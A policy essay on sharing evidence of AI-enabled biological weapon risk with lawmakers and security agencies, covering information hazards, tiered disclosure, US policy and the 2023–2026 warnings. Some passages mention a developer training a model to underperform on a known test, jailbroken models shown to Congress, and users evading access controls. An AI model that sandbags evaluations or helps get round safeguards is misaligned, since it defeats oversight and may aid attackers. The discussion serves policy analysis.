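# Sharing Evidence of AI-Enabled Biological Risk with Lawmakers and Security Agencies

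## What is shared, with whom, and how it could do harm

AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers test whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. Those who find evidence of this risk must decide whom to tell and how much to share. Lawmakers want evidence before they pass a law or approve funding. Security agencies (defence, intelligence and homeland security) want details that could also help an attacker or a government with its own weapons programme. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when an advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing two papers on avian influenza. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says the arguments on both sides of that dispute remain largely unresolved. The evidence about AI is more recent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says preliminary tests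 suggest that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but it describes the evidence as limited and contested.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model in a few weeks. It recruits sixty trained biologists, gives half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and sets everyone a harmless task that resembles one difficult step in making a biological weapon. Eighteen of the thirty with the model complete the task, compared with nine of those with the search engine. Meanwhile, staff monitoring the company's previous model, which is already on sale, notice questions about the same step from a handful of accounts.

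The company has run a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes several methods: automated question sets; "red-teaming", in which people or other AI models try to draw harmful abilities out of a system; and randomised trials, in which participants attempt a task with or without the system. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful or stand-in task with the AI system than without it. In the invented test, the success rate rises from 30% to 60%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. With so few participants, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 54 points, so the true gain could be small or very large. The search engine matters too because, as Pannu and colleagues stress, the risk that counts is what an AI model adds to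 what older tools already offer.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so if the company's result were a fluke, any harm from the false alarm, such as wasted public money or a bad law, would fall outside it.

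Bostrom distinguishes hazards by the kind of information shared. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without details, since a capable developer may need only the idea. He also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent possibility raises the risk even though the facts are already public. This happens because someone who wants to do harm has to find the few options that would work among countless others, and a defender who reveals which threat worries him most shortens that search.

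Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. Japan read the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and started a programme. Al-Qaeda started its own after noticing American concern about bioterrorism. They cite only one history for each example, and two examples cannot show how often a warning has this effect. Bostrom does not estimate how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He adds that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who discovers a secret infers that it is worth having.

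*Bioinfohazards*, an online essay by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish on when to talk about biological threats, warns as much about careless people as about malicious ones. In one of its made-up examples, a researcher publishes a cautious report about a threat, and a second researcher, who also wants to prevent harm, follows it with a paper full of laboratory detail. A rival laboratory or a journalist could reveal similar detail by trying to reproduce the company's finding in public.

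Most biological information is also dual use, meaning it can help or harm. An ability that helps trained biologists past a hard step would presumably help a vaccine laboratory too. Lewis and colleagues judge hazard by comparison because they find no clear line between biology that is safe to share and biology that should stay secret. Information is more dangerous the more it adds to what anyone can already find, and when a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. The danger also depends on who is likely to misuse the information, since a fact that is useless to a lone terrorist may be what a rogue state lacks.

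### The layers of a finding

The company does not have to choose between telling everything and telling nothing, because its finding comes apart into at least six layers.

The least specific evidence shared is a warning that AI may soon help people make biological weapons, with no model, test or step attached. Technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter with such a warning in June 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), they told lawmakers that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Such a warning can support measures that make sense whichever step AI helps with, but it gives legislators no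 way to check the claim or rank it against other warnings. An attacker learns little from it that isn't already in government documents, though each repetition makes the idea more prominent.

The headline result includes the model's name and the size of the effect. With this information, a legislator can ask why the company still intends to sell the product, and a regulator can compare it with others. An attacker learns which product to buy and that people with some training benefit from it. He also learns that the task can be done, which Bostrom considers valuable information in itself.

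Nobody can judge the headline result without knowing the test method. A lawmaker who hears only that the model "doubled" the success rate will not suspect that the true gain could be as small as 6 percentage points. The number of participants, the comparison with a search engine and the statistics are almost harmless to release. But the company designed the task around where a would-be attacker gets stuck, so the task and its marking scheme reveal where that is.

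A full threat model goes further and specifies who might attack, by what route, and where AI would help. Health officials could use it to decide which treatments to stockpile, and police could use it to decide which purchases to check more closely. An attacker could use it as a plan from which experts had already removed the approaches that wouldn't work. Bostrom's point about search applies most strongly here, because the better defenders are at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

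A narrower kind of information is the specific weakness in the model, meaning the circumstances in which its safeguards fail. Engineers who can repair the fault need this information urgently, while legislators have little need for it. It is very useful to an attacker while the faulty model remains available, but less so after a repair, unless other models share the fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large AI developers exchange safety information, already lists exploitable flaws in models separately from dangerous capabilities.

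The last kind of evidence is information about actual users, in this case the accounts that asked about the difficult step. It can help show what users intend, which a test with volunteers cannot do, and investigators can act on it. An attacker who saw it would learn what the company notices and which accounts to abandon. Sharing it can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, since some of the accounts may well belong to legitimate researchers.

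### Who could receive it

A layer's value depends on what the recipient can do with it. Crawford and colleagues observe that telling one key researcher sometimes provides nearly all the benefit of disclosure while avoiding most of the risk.

Legislators can pass laws, approve budgets and question witnesses in hearings. They can require an AI company to test its models or a DNA supplier to screen its customers. Their staff do much of the reading. Legislators cannot rerun an experiment, and few could assess one without help. If nobody tells them about a risk, defences against it may go unfunded, which Crawford and colleagues list among the drawbacks of secrecy.

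Civilian testing institutes can rerun the experiment and try other companies' models on the same task. Britain set up the first such institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These institutes need the method and often the model itself, and they employ people who can understand both. Steph Guerra, for example, who built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models for national-security weaknesses, describes herself in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) as a biologist by training.

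Health agencies prepare countermeasures such as vaccines, treatments and systems for detecting outbreaks early. They can use the part of the threat model that describes what to prepare for, but they don't need to know about the fault in the safeguards. Some of this work now happens outside government departments. The British government is founding an independent non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, to speed up detection and the development of medicines, according to the official text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

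Security agencies can investigate suspicious accounts using intelligence that no company holds, and they can test models in secret. Pannu and colleagues note that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. These agencies are also the closest to any weapons work a state might undertake.

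The public includes outside scientists who might find a mistake in the test, voters who might press for a law, and attackers. The company cannot take back what it publishes. Tiered disclosure is meant to account for the differences between recipients by giving them different levels of detail about the same finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sketches one scheme.

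### The American definition, and the policy now in force

American rules on dangerous biological knowledge developed around laboratory research, and for years their central term was "dual-use research of concern". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal policy of May 2024, which defines the term as life sciences research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies" that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health and safety, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security.

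The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy and remains in force in December 2026. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) listed it in a survey of recent measures and mentioned no successor. The policy's main category is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which federal agencies may not fund. This is work with a biological agent that is meant to produce, produces or substantially risks any of seven listed outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy mentions information hazards only as one example of those consequences.

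Parts of the new system are unfinished. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps suspect projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, ending on 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. It gave the institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review bodies.

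Neither policy fits the company's finding well. The 2026 rules apply to researchers and institutions that take federal money for life sciences, and the prohibition covers purely computational work only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. For AI, the rules have the White House science office convene a group of officials to monitor developments. A company that tests its own model with its own money, and takes no federal money for life sciences, has no duty under these rules to report the result to anyone.

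### Why an AI finding differs from a laboratory result

A dangerous laboratory result usually becomes public through a manuscript, which a journal can delay or cut. The company's finding concerns a model that is about to be released and whose predecessor people already use. Keeping the finding secret avoids alerting attackers to the model's ability, but it protects less than it would in virology because, once the model is on sale, they can get its help without ever hearing of the finding. However, the company can postpone the release, strengthen the safeguards or restrict who gets access, options that don't exist for a property of a virus. These remedies fail if the company has let others download and run the model.

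Evidence that a model is dangerous often comes from the company selling it. Academic careers reward publication, as Lewis and colleagues point out, and that pushes university scientists towards disclosure. A company's incentives are less clear, because a frightening result might delay a profitable launch or advertise how capable the product is. In both cases outsiders have reason to check the company's claims, but checking is difficult. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, existing antitoxins would not work against it. Other laboratories later obtained samples, and their tests contradicted that claim. Only people to whom a company grants access can test its claims about an unreleased model in this way. Some prospective recipients of the evidence also depend on AI companies. The British lab will start with £100 million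 of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in access to their models.

A competitor may reach the same capability within months, and its product may have weaker safeguards. Pannu and colleagues give one indication of the pace. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than a set amount of computation. By the time Pannu and colleagues wrote, developers had already built genetic models above that threshold, and a new administration had revoked the order. The example concerns size, which is a poor guide to danger. Still, keeping the first model's name secret is much more useful if competitors take years to catch up. If they catch up quickly, secrecy soon loses its value and lawmakers have less time to act on a warning.

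People take four positions on this choice, some of which are compatible. Advocates of open warning want lawmakers and the public to hear of such findings promptly, with enough evidence to act on. Advocates of restriction would keep dangerous findings within a small circle unless someone can show that wider release would do more good than harm. Some people favour giving security agencies the details, arguing that only these agencies can compare a finding with what is known about real attackers. Others would keep defence and intelligence bodies at a distance because they fear that knowledge gathered for protection will be used in a weapons programme.

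## The case for warning lawmakers openly

People who favour open warning argue that lawmakers need evidence they can discuss in public. A law that makes DNA suppliers screen their customers, or AI companies test their models, imposes costs on firms that may object, and a senator who supports it has to explain publicly why those costs are justified. If she learned the reason in a secret briefing, she can vote on it, but she can't use it to persuade a colleague who wasn't there. Secrecy also puts biodefence at a disadvantage in budget debates, where it competes with programmes whose supporters can describe their needs freely. It weakens oversight too, because a committee has to know about a danger before it can ask an agency why it ignored it.

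AI companies release new models every few months, while a bill can take years, so lawmakers who first hear of a danger once it is obvious have already lost time they needed. The history of DNA screening offers a precedent. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology was dual use. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps by government and private companies. The first federal guidance on screening came eight years after the synthesis and was voluntary. But the poliovirus result was public from the start, so making a danger public doesn't guarantee a quick response.

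The strongest version of this position requires publishing only the parts of a finding that legislators can use: that the risk exists, how large the measured effect was, and how the test worked. The task itself, the full threat model and any weaknesses in the safeguards can stay private.

### What biosecurity practitioners think

For *Anonymous answers*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen mid-career and senior biosecurity experts and published eleven replies about information hazards without naming the speakers. The replies concern biology in general and hardly discuss AI. The organisation chose people it considered trustworthy, so the collection is a good guide to the arguments in the field but doesn't reliably show how many people hold each one.

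Several of the experts think information is now too tightly restricted. When Expert 3 entered the field, even defining the problem was surprisingly hard because colleagues would not spell it out. This expert thinks secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and leaves outsiders doubting whether the worry is justified. Small groups with similar backgrounds also miss solutions that an engineer or a social scientist might see. Expert 7 says a few people have used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence, and suspects their threat models contain severe mistakes that outsiders cannot find. That suspicion is worth taking seriously because, in the botulinum case, outside tests contradicted the discoverers.

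Expert 5 says that people who screen orders for synthetic DNA can ask the government which sequences are dangerous, but the government tells them only some of what it knows, so they have to stop dangerous orders using an incomplete list. Expert 9 argues that fixing some vulnerabilities takes political action and money, and that keeping them secret denies governments the chance to fix them. This expert once had to decide how to talk about the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and concluded that the threat was getting too little attention and that there were policies that could reduce it.

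Expert 11, the most cautious, worries about attention hazards, in which a warning draws attackers' attention to a threat, and recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. The section on the case for restriction considers whether warnings really do prompt attackers. Expert 8 complains about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also thinks caution has had unpleasant side effects. Expert 1 wants people to talk about the threats but never to give instructions for carrying them out.

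The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Expert 11 would still talk to policymakers, and would go public if that were the only way to reach them. Expert 9 distinguishes between engaging policymakers and publishing an opinion piece. The camps differ mainly over whether a warning can be effective if only officials hear it. Advocates of openness believe it can't, at least when the remedy is a law.

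### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

One of the best-known warnings began in private. In April 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Big Take*, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a secure government building beside the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes with ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that the recipe came from a chatbot. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, supplied the synthetic DNA. Casagrande was there to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He had been testing Anthropic's model, and the company left him free to tell the government what he found.

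The officials in the room learned far more than the public, which heard of the demonstration about sixteen months later. Published accounts still disagree about which chatbot was used. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen, while according to a New York Times report, carried on the laboratory's website as MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt put his questions to ChatGPT. The box was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it showed that someone could buy the ingredients, but Bloomberg acknowledged that they were not infectious without technical laboratory work. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, thought the display proved nothing and had fooled people without scientific training. He could make that objection only after the story became public.

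In public testimony on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply knowledge that would-be attackers cannot get from Google or textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that the models could fill in some difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He said he was describing the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a fuller briefing in private. The testimony does not include pathogen names, particular steps, test questions or scores. Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* that members of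 both parties voiced alarm.

Without a score or a comparison with older tools, senators could not tell how strong the evidence was. But Amodei's forecast covered three years, ending in July 2026, so anyone could check it later. In June 2026, he signed a letter that called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", so the most alarming reading of his testimony had not become the agreed view by the deadline. This doesn't refute his forecast, because it assumed no safeguards and his company had added some by then.

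Casagrande (2023) gave lawmakers much more to assess in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, his 6 December 2023 statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI. He explained that his team had written several dozen questions and put each to the models at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, yet they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team also ran a smaller set of questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated older models. These versions did significantly worse, which suggested that newer models would make fewer errors.

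Casagrande also reported less alarming evidence. In a trial by the research organisation RAND, with help from his firm, teams of researchers planned a biological attack on paper, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the scientific side. The trial involved few teams, and Casagrande told the senators that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle how much the models helped. He called the document a summary of what could be "shared publicly". It gave lawmakers reasons for both concern and doubt without revealing the questions or the answers. Casagrande also listed the kinds of help the models gave, but could have cut much of the list without weakening his argument.

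Congress received two kinds of closed briefing in one week in April 2026, and judging by published accounts, neither was about biology. On Thursday, April 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. An aide told Axios that the briefings covered the companies' new models and their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). The companies confirmed that they had briefed Congress but did not disclose what they had shown.

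The day before, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre had shown House members "jailbroken" models, whose built-in safeguards had been removed or bypassed. *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's reprint of a Politico report, describes a closed session in which members could type their own questions. The organisers concealed the models' names. The discussion centred on bombings and mass shootings. Several members later described the session to reporters, including what they had asked and how quickly the answers came.

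The session for the whole House is relevant to the anonymous experts' disagreement. It was closed to the public, but the press reported its main message the same day, which suggests that a warning to a legislature is hard to keep secret. The disclosure did little harm because, as Representative Andy Ogles remarked, most of the tools were already easy to obtain. Members told Axios that the demonstration made regulation feel more urgent to them. However, a quick answer from a machine is not necessarily correct, and neither report mentions a comparison with search engine results.

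The June 2026 letter was public from the outset. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates its release to the evening of 3 June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published the full text and signatures in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed alongside Altman and Amodei, as did the heads of companies that make synthetic DNA, former defence officials and well-known academic biologists. To support their warning about knowledge barriers, the signatories pointed out that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedure, but they disclosed no test results from any of the companies.

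Anthropic gave more detail in September, when it published a threat assessment describing five cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that two of the cases involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. The company saw the cases as a sign that states of concern were evading its access controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat, and acknowledged that a user's intent is hard to establish. Anthropic thus published evidence about actual users that a company might have been expected to share only with investigators.

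### When a general warning is enough

The June letter could remain vague because the remedy it asked for does not depend on the details of the threat. Its signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep a record. A design on a computer harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint where suppliers can intercept misuse. Screening at that point works regardless of which chatbot the customer consulted or which hard step it explained. To vote for screening, a lawmaker needs to believe only that synthetic DNA can be a route to a weapon and that more people may soon know how to use it, and the letter can make both claims without revealing secrets.

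The signatories also told legislators that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Even if the companies were wrong about their models, the law would address a danger that scientists and governments have recognised for decades. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published by the Institute for Progress, the think tank that co-organised the letter, argues for a mandate largely by pointing to the gaps that two decades of voluntary screening have left.

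Under such a law, someone would still have to decide which sequences a supplier should flag, so the sensitive detail would go to the agency that sets the rules and the people who run the checks. Expert 5 says the government keeps these same people only partly informed. Mehta and Hopkins add that AI tools are making it easier to design sequences that escape screening, and that rules built around fixed lists may soon be obsolete. The engineers who maintain the screening software would need the specifics of any such finding, but Congress would only need to know that the standard must be updated, and could order an agency to do it.

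A general warning is much less useful for setting a capability threshold in law. Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that raised trained biologists' success on a weapons-related task by more than 20 percentage points. The imaginary company measured an uplift of 30 points, with a plausible range from 6 to 54, so its model could be above or below the limit. To write the rule, lawmakers would have to choose the task, the participants, the comparison tool and the permitted margin of error. Naming the task in the statute would reveal to attackers which step matters. It would also let a developer train its model to do badly on that test while leaving similar abilities intact.

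One way around this is for a public law to require testing while an agency keeps the test questions secret. Amodei proposed something similar in 2023. He wanted Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the process. He also warned that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. Legislators would still have to trust the agency's judgement, and it is unclear whether they can assess evidence they aren't allowed to see.

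Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, suggests triggers for action that lawmakers could state in ordinary language. When bird flu infected a father and daughter in Cambodia in 2023, he advised against alerting the president because his team had already defined an emergency as sustained spread between people. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) proposes similar agreements for AI. One trigger is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to overcome experimental problems that once needed an expert. Another is an order for an AI-designed sequence of concern. Each trigger comes with an action decided in advance. Congress could debate such triggers openly, although a report that one had been met would probably contain sensitive facts.

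Panjabi's argument also shows a weakness in general warnings. He writes that readers of Anthropic's five cases tend to conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and nothing is wrong. Neither conclusion helps a government decide what to do next.

### What Congress and the White House did

Some of the legislative response came before the warnings. In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo urged the executive branch to address biosecurity risks from AI. Two sets of bills on gene synthesis followed on 18 and 21 July 2023, days before Amodei testified. By Mehta and Hopkins's count, federal actions on synthesis screening rose from three between 2006 and 2018 to eighteen from 2022 to early 2026. The count includes letters, strategies, reports and an announcement, and none of the eighteen is an enacted federal law.

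The White House acted before Congress. President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six months after Casagrande's visit and three months after the hearing. It called on agencies that fund life sciences to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Bloomberg credits the black box with alerting officials to the danger, but does not claim that it led to the order. On 10 April 2024, House members wrote to the executive branch urging stronger screening. Their letter, released by Rep. Julia Brownley's office (2024), cites a public report on AI and biological weapons from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The members also requested confidential reports on attempts to test the screening system, so they used open evidence to support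 their request but wanted the details of weaknesses kept private.

The White House published its screening framework later that month, but President Trump withdrew the AI order it was based on. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days so that it had stronger enforcement and covered privately funded buyers. Mehta and Hopkins found that the new version was still pending in March 2026.

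Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026, the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record of the hearing where Amodei testified, shows that Klobuchar attended. Nobody has shown that the hearing influenced her bill, which also closely follows Trump's 2025 order. The bill was four months old when the June letter appeared, and Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reported that policy advocates thought the executives' backing significantly helped its chances. But on 9 October, Panjabi wrote that the bill had not moved since January.

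State legislators introduced their own screening bills in New York in January 2025 and in California in February 2026. The European Union proposed a mandate in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. All these proposals predate the June letter, so the companies were joining an existing campaign.

Officials had been hearing warnings about AI and biological weapons for about two years when the government cut the health department's workforce and budget. Those cuts stalled important biosecurity work, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that staffing cuts early in Trump's second term had also depleted the White House's expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild the country's defenses against biological weapons.

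The record therefore only partly supports the case for openness. Warnings gave lawmakers arguments they could repeat in public, as Brownley did in her letter. But Congress had heard the case for screening many times by 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins blame the delay on gridlock and disputes over jurisdiction. More disclosure would not obviously resolve either problem.

### The charge of self-interest

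Companies that warn about their own AI models invite suspicion, because an alarming claim about a model is also a claim that the model is powerful. Chemjobber called Casagrande's demonstration "publicity-via-alarmism". In a Fortune report on the June letter, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the danger as one that the companies' "own technology has helped create".

The letter's demands would impose costs on DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines, while the AI companies whose leaders signed it would take on no new duty. Some large suppliers also signed, but they could have a commercial motive. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily and may gain an advantage over smaller rivals. In reply, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points to free and low-cost screening tools that smaller suppliers can use. These tools make checking sequences cheaper,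 but a small firm would still need staff to verify customers and investigate suspicious orders.

AI executives have also asked for rules that would bind their own companies. Amodei's 2023 proposal would have applied to Anthropic's models, and he told senators that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". On the day the June letter came out, Altman met White House officials and lawmakers to discuss tougher requirements for model developers, according to Mail.ru's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. These requests could still serve the companies' own interests, because a large AI developer, like a large DNA supplier, may be able to afford compliance more easily than its rivals.

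Many of the letter's signatories do not sell AI models. They include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Richard Ebright, a co-founder of the campaign group Biosafety Now. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who now runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote that she signed because screening was a practical and effective way to reduce a growing risk. Their support is good evidence that screening makes sense to people outside the industry. It is much weaker evidence for the companies' claims about their models, because the letter was worded so that people who doubted those claims could still sign.

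Self-interest is a stronger objection to private briefings than to public ones. In private, a company can choose its evidence and propose the remedy it prefers with no rival or critic there to respond. In public, it can still choose which findings to release, and it may leave out a frightening result about its own product. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release so that governments don't have to rely on what companies volunteer.

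## The case for restricting dangerous findings by default

Advocates of restriction can accept most of the case for warning lawmakers, because they object mainly to spreading details that would help an attacker. Nobody can take back a detail once it is public. The chance that someone will misuse it may be small, but a successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people. Most of the benefit of sharing a detail comes from telling the few people who can act on it, which can be done privately. So anyone who wants to share it more widely should have to show that the added benefit outweighs the added risk.

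### From irreversibility to the burden of proof

A company can later publish a detail it withheld, but it can't take back one it has published. The harm may also come long after publication. Crawford and colleagues point out that the smallpox genome went online before anyone could build an organism from a genetic sequence, and it was still online when DNA synthesis became cheap. Similarly, a description of the step where trained biologists get stuck might be useless to an amateur today but valuable once AI models can guide him through the other steps.

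The argument about rare catastrophes depends on multiplying the probability of an attack by the number of people it would kill. Suppose that publishing the imaginary company's full threat model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that killed a million people. The expected number of deaths would be 100, so publication would have to save more than 100 lives on average to be worthwhile. But nobody knows the probability, and at 1 in 10 million the expected number of deaths falls to 0.1. Lewis and colleagues think such uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, which is a reason to let at least some outsiders study the finding.

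Critics can apply the same reasoning to silence, which also carries a small chance of catastrophe. A health agency may fail to prepare for an attack it would otherwise have expected, and those deaths would be just as permanent. Advocates of restriction can reply that staying silent now preserves the option of speaking later, but that reply is weaker when time is short. The company plans to release its model within weeks, and after that a warning can no longer stop the release.

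Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) suspect that publishing the details widely often does less good than it seems to, as they explain in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for people taking an introductory course on pandemics. Engineers can usually patch a software flaw once someone reports it, but repairing a specific weakness in biological defences is often vastly harder. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly, also work against a wide range of threats, so learning of one more threat may not change anyone's plans. They accept that very careful disclosure is sometimes right, for example to a small number of people who could develop countermeasures.

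Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to estimate how much risk early publication adds, using an example they call contrived. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years' time whatever anyone does now. Publishing it today lengthens exposure from 20 years to 30, which raises the design's contribution by half, from 5% to 7.5%. They describe this as 2.5 percentage points of extra risk, which overstates the increase because they defined the 5% as a share of the total risk, not as a probability. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 4%, the increase would be 0.1 percentage points. An extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a global catastrophe is still a very large risk to take to publish one idea. However, the example assumes that ten more years of open discussion would not improve defences.

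Lewis and colleagues come closest to saying that secrecy should always be the default when they discuss mousepox. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised the possibility of a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same mistake with a contagious virus. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues note these benefits, but conclude that when the worst outcome threatens civilisation, the reasons for disclosure may have to "clear a higher bar". The burden of proof therefore grows with the possible harm, so it would be lower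 for a finding about a weapon that could kill only a few people.

### Deciding before the result exists

Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information, consider how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and disclose it in the way that puts attackers at the greatest disadvantage.

Predicting which findings will be dangerous matters because a late attempt at secrecy can do more harm than openness. A public dispute over whether to release a finding draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. The company could avoid this by deciding, before it recruits its sixty biologists, who will see the task and the results. One warning sign is information that substitutes for a resource attackers lack. An AI model that guides people through laboratory work substitutes for skill,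 so a detailed account of where it succeeds deserves particular care.

The balance between good and bad uses depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing easily discovered facts if the attackers are few and highly capable, because such attackers probably know them already. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never make even an easy discovery. AI makes this harder to judge. It may enable more unskilled people to attempt an attack, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But withholding a fact achieves less if a novice can get it from a chatbot.

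Lewis and colleagues look for options between disclosing a finding in full and staying silent. Authors can check who is reading the material, avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a discovery, or write in language that only specialists follow easily. They can also rely on papers seldom conveying the practical know-how of laboratory work. Lewis and colleagues warn that these barriers may not last as science becomes more accessible, and chatbots that explain jargon have already made specialist language less of a barrier. Checking who receives the material still works. Atanda and colleagues have devised scoring forms to help researchers decide when limits are necessary.

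### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone who holds a finding is careful and well-meaning, one of them may wrongly decide to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants the common good and any member can act alone. Each member estimates whether acting would do good, and each estimate contains some error. If acting would do harm, the average member may well see that, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic member. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

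Suppose ten people know the company's full threat model and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe and publishing it. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one person publishes is about 40%. With N people and an error rate of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

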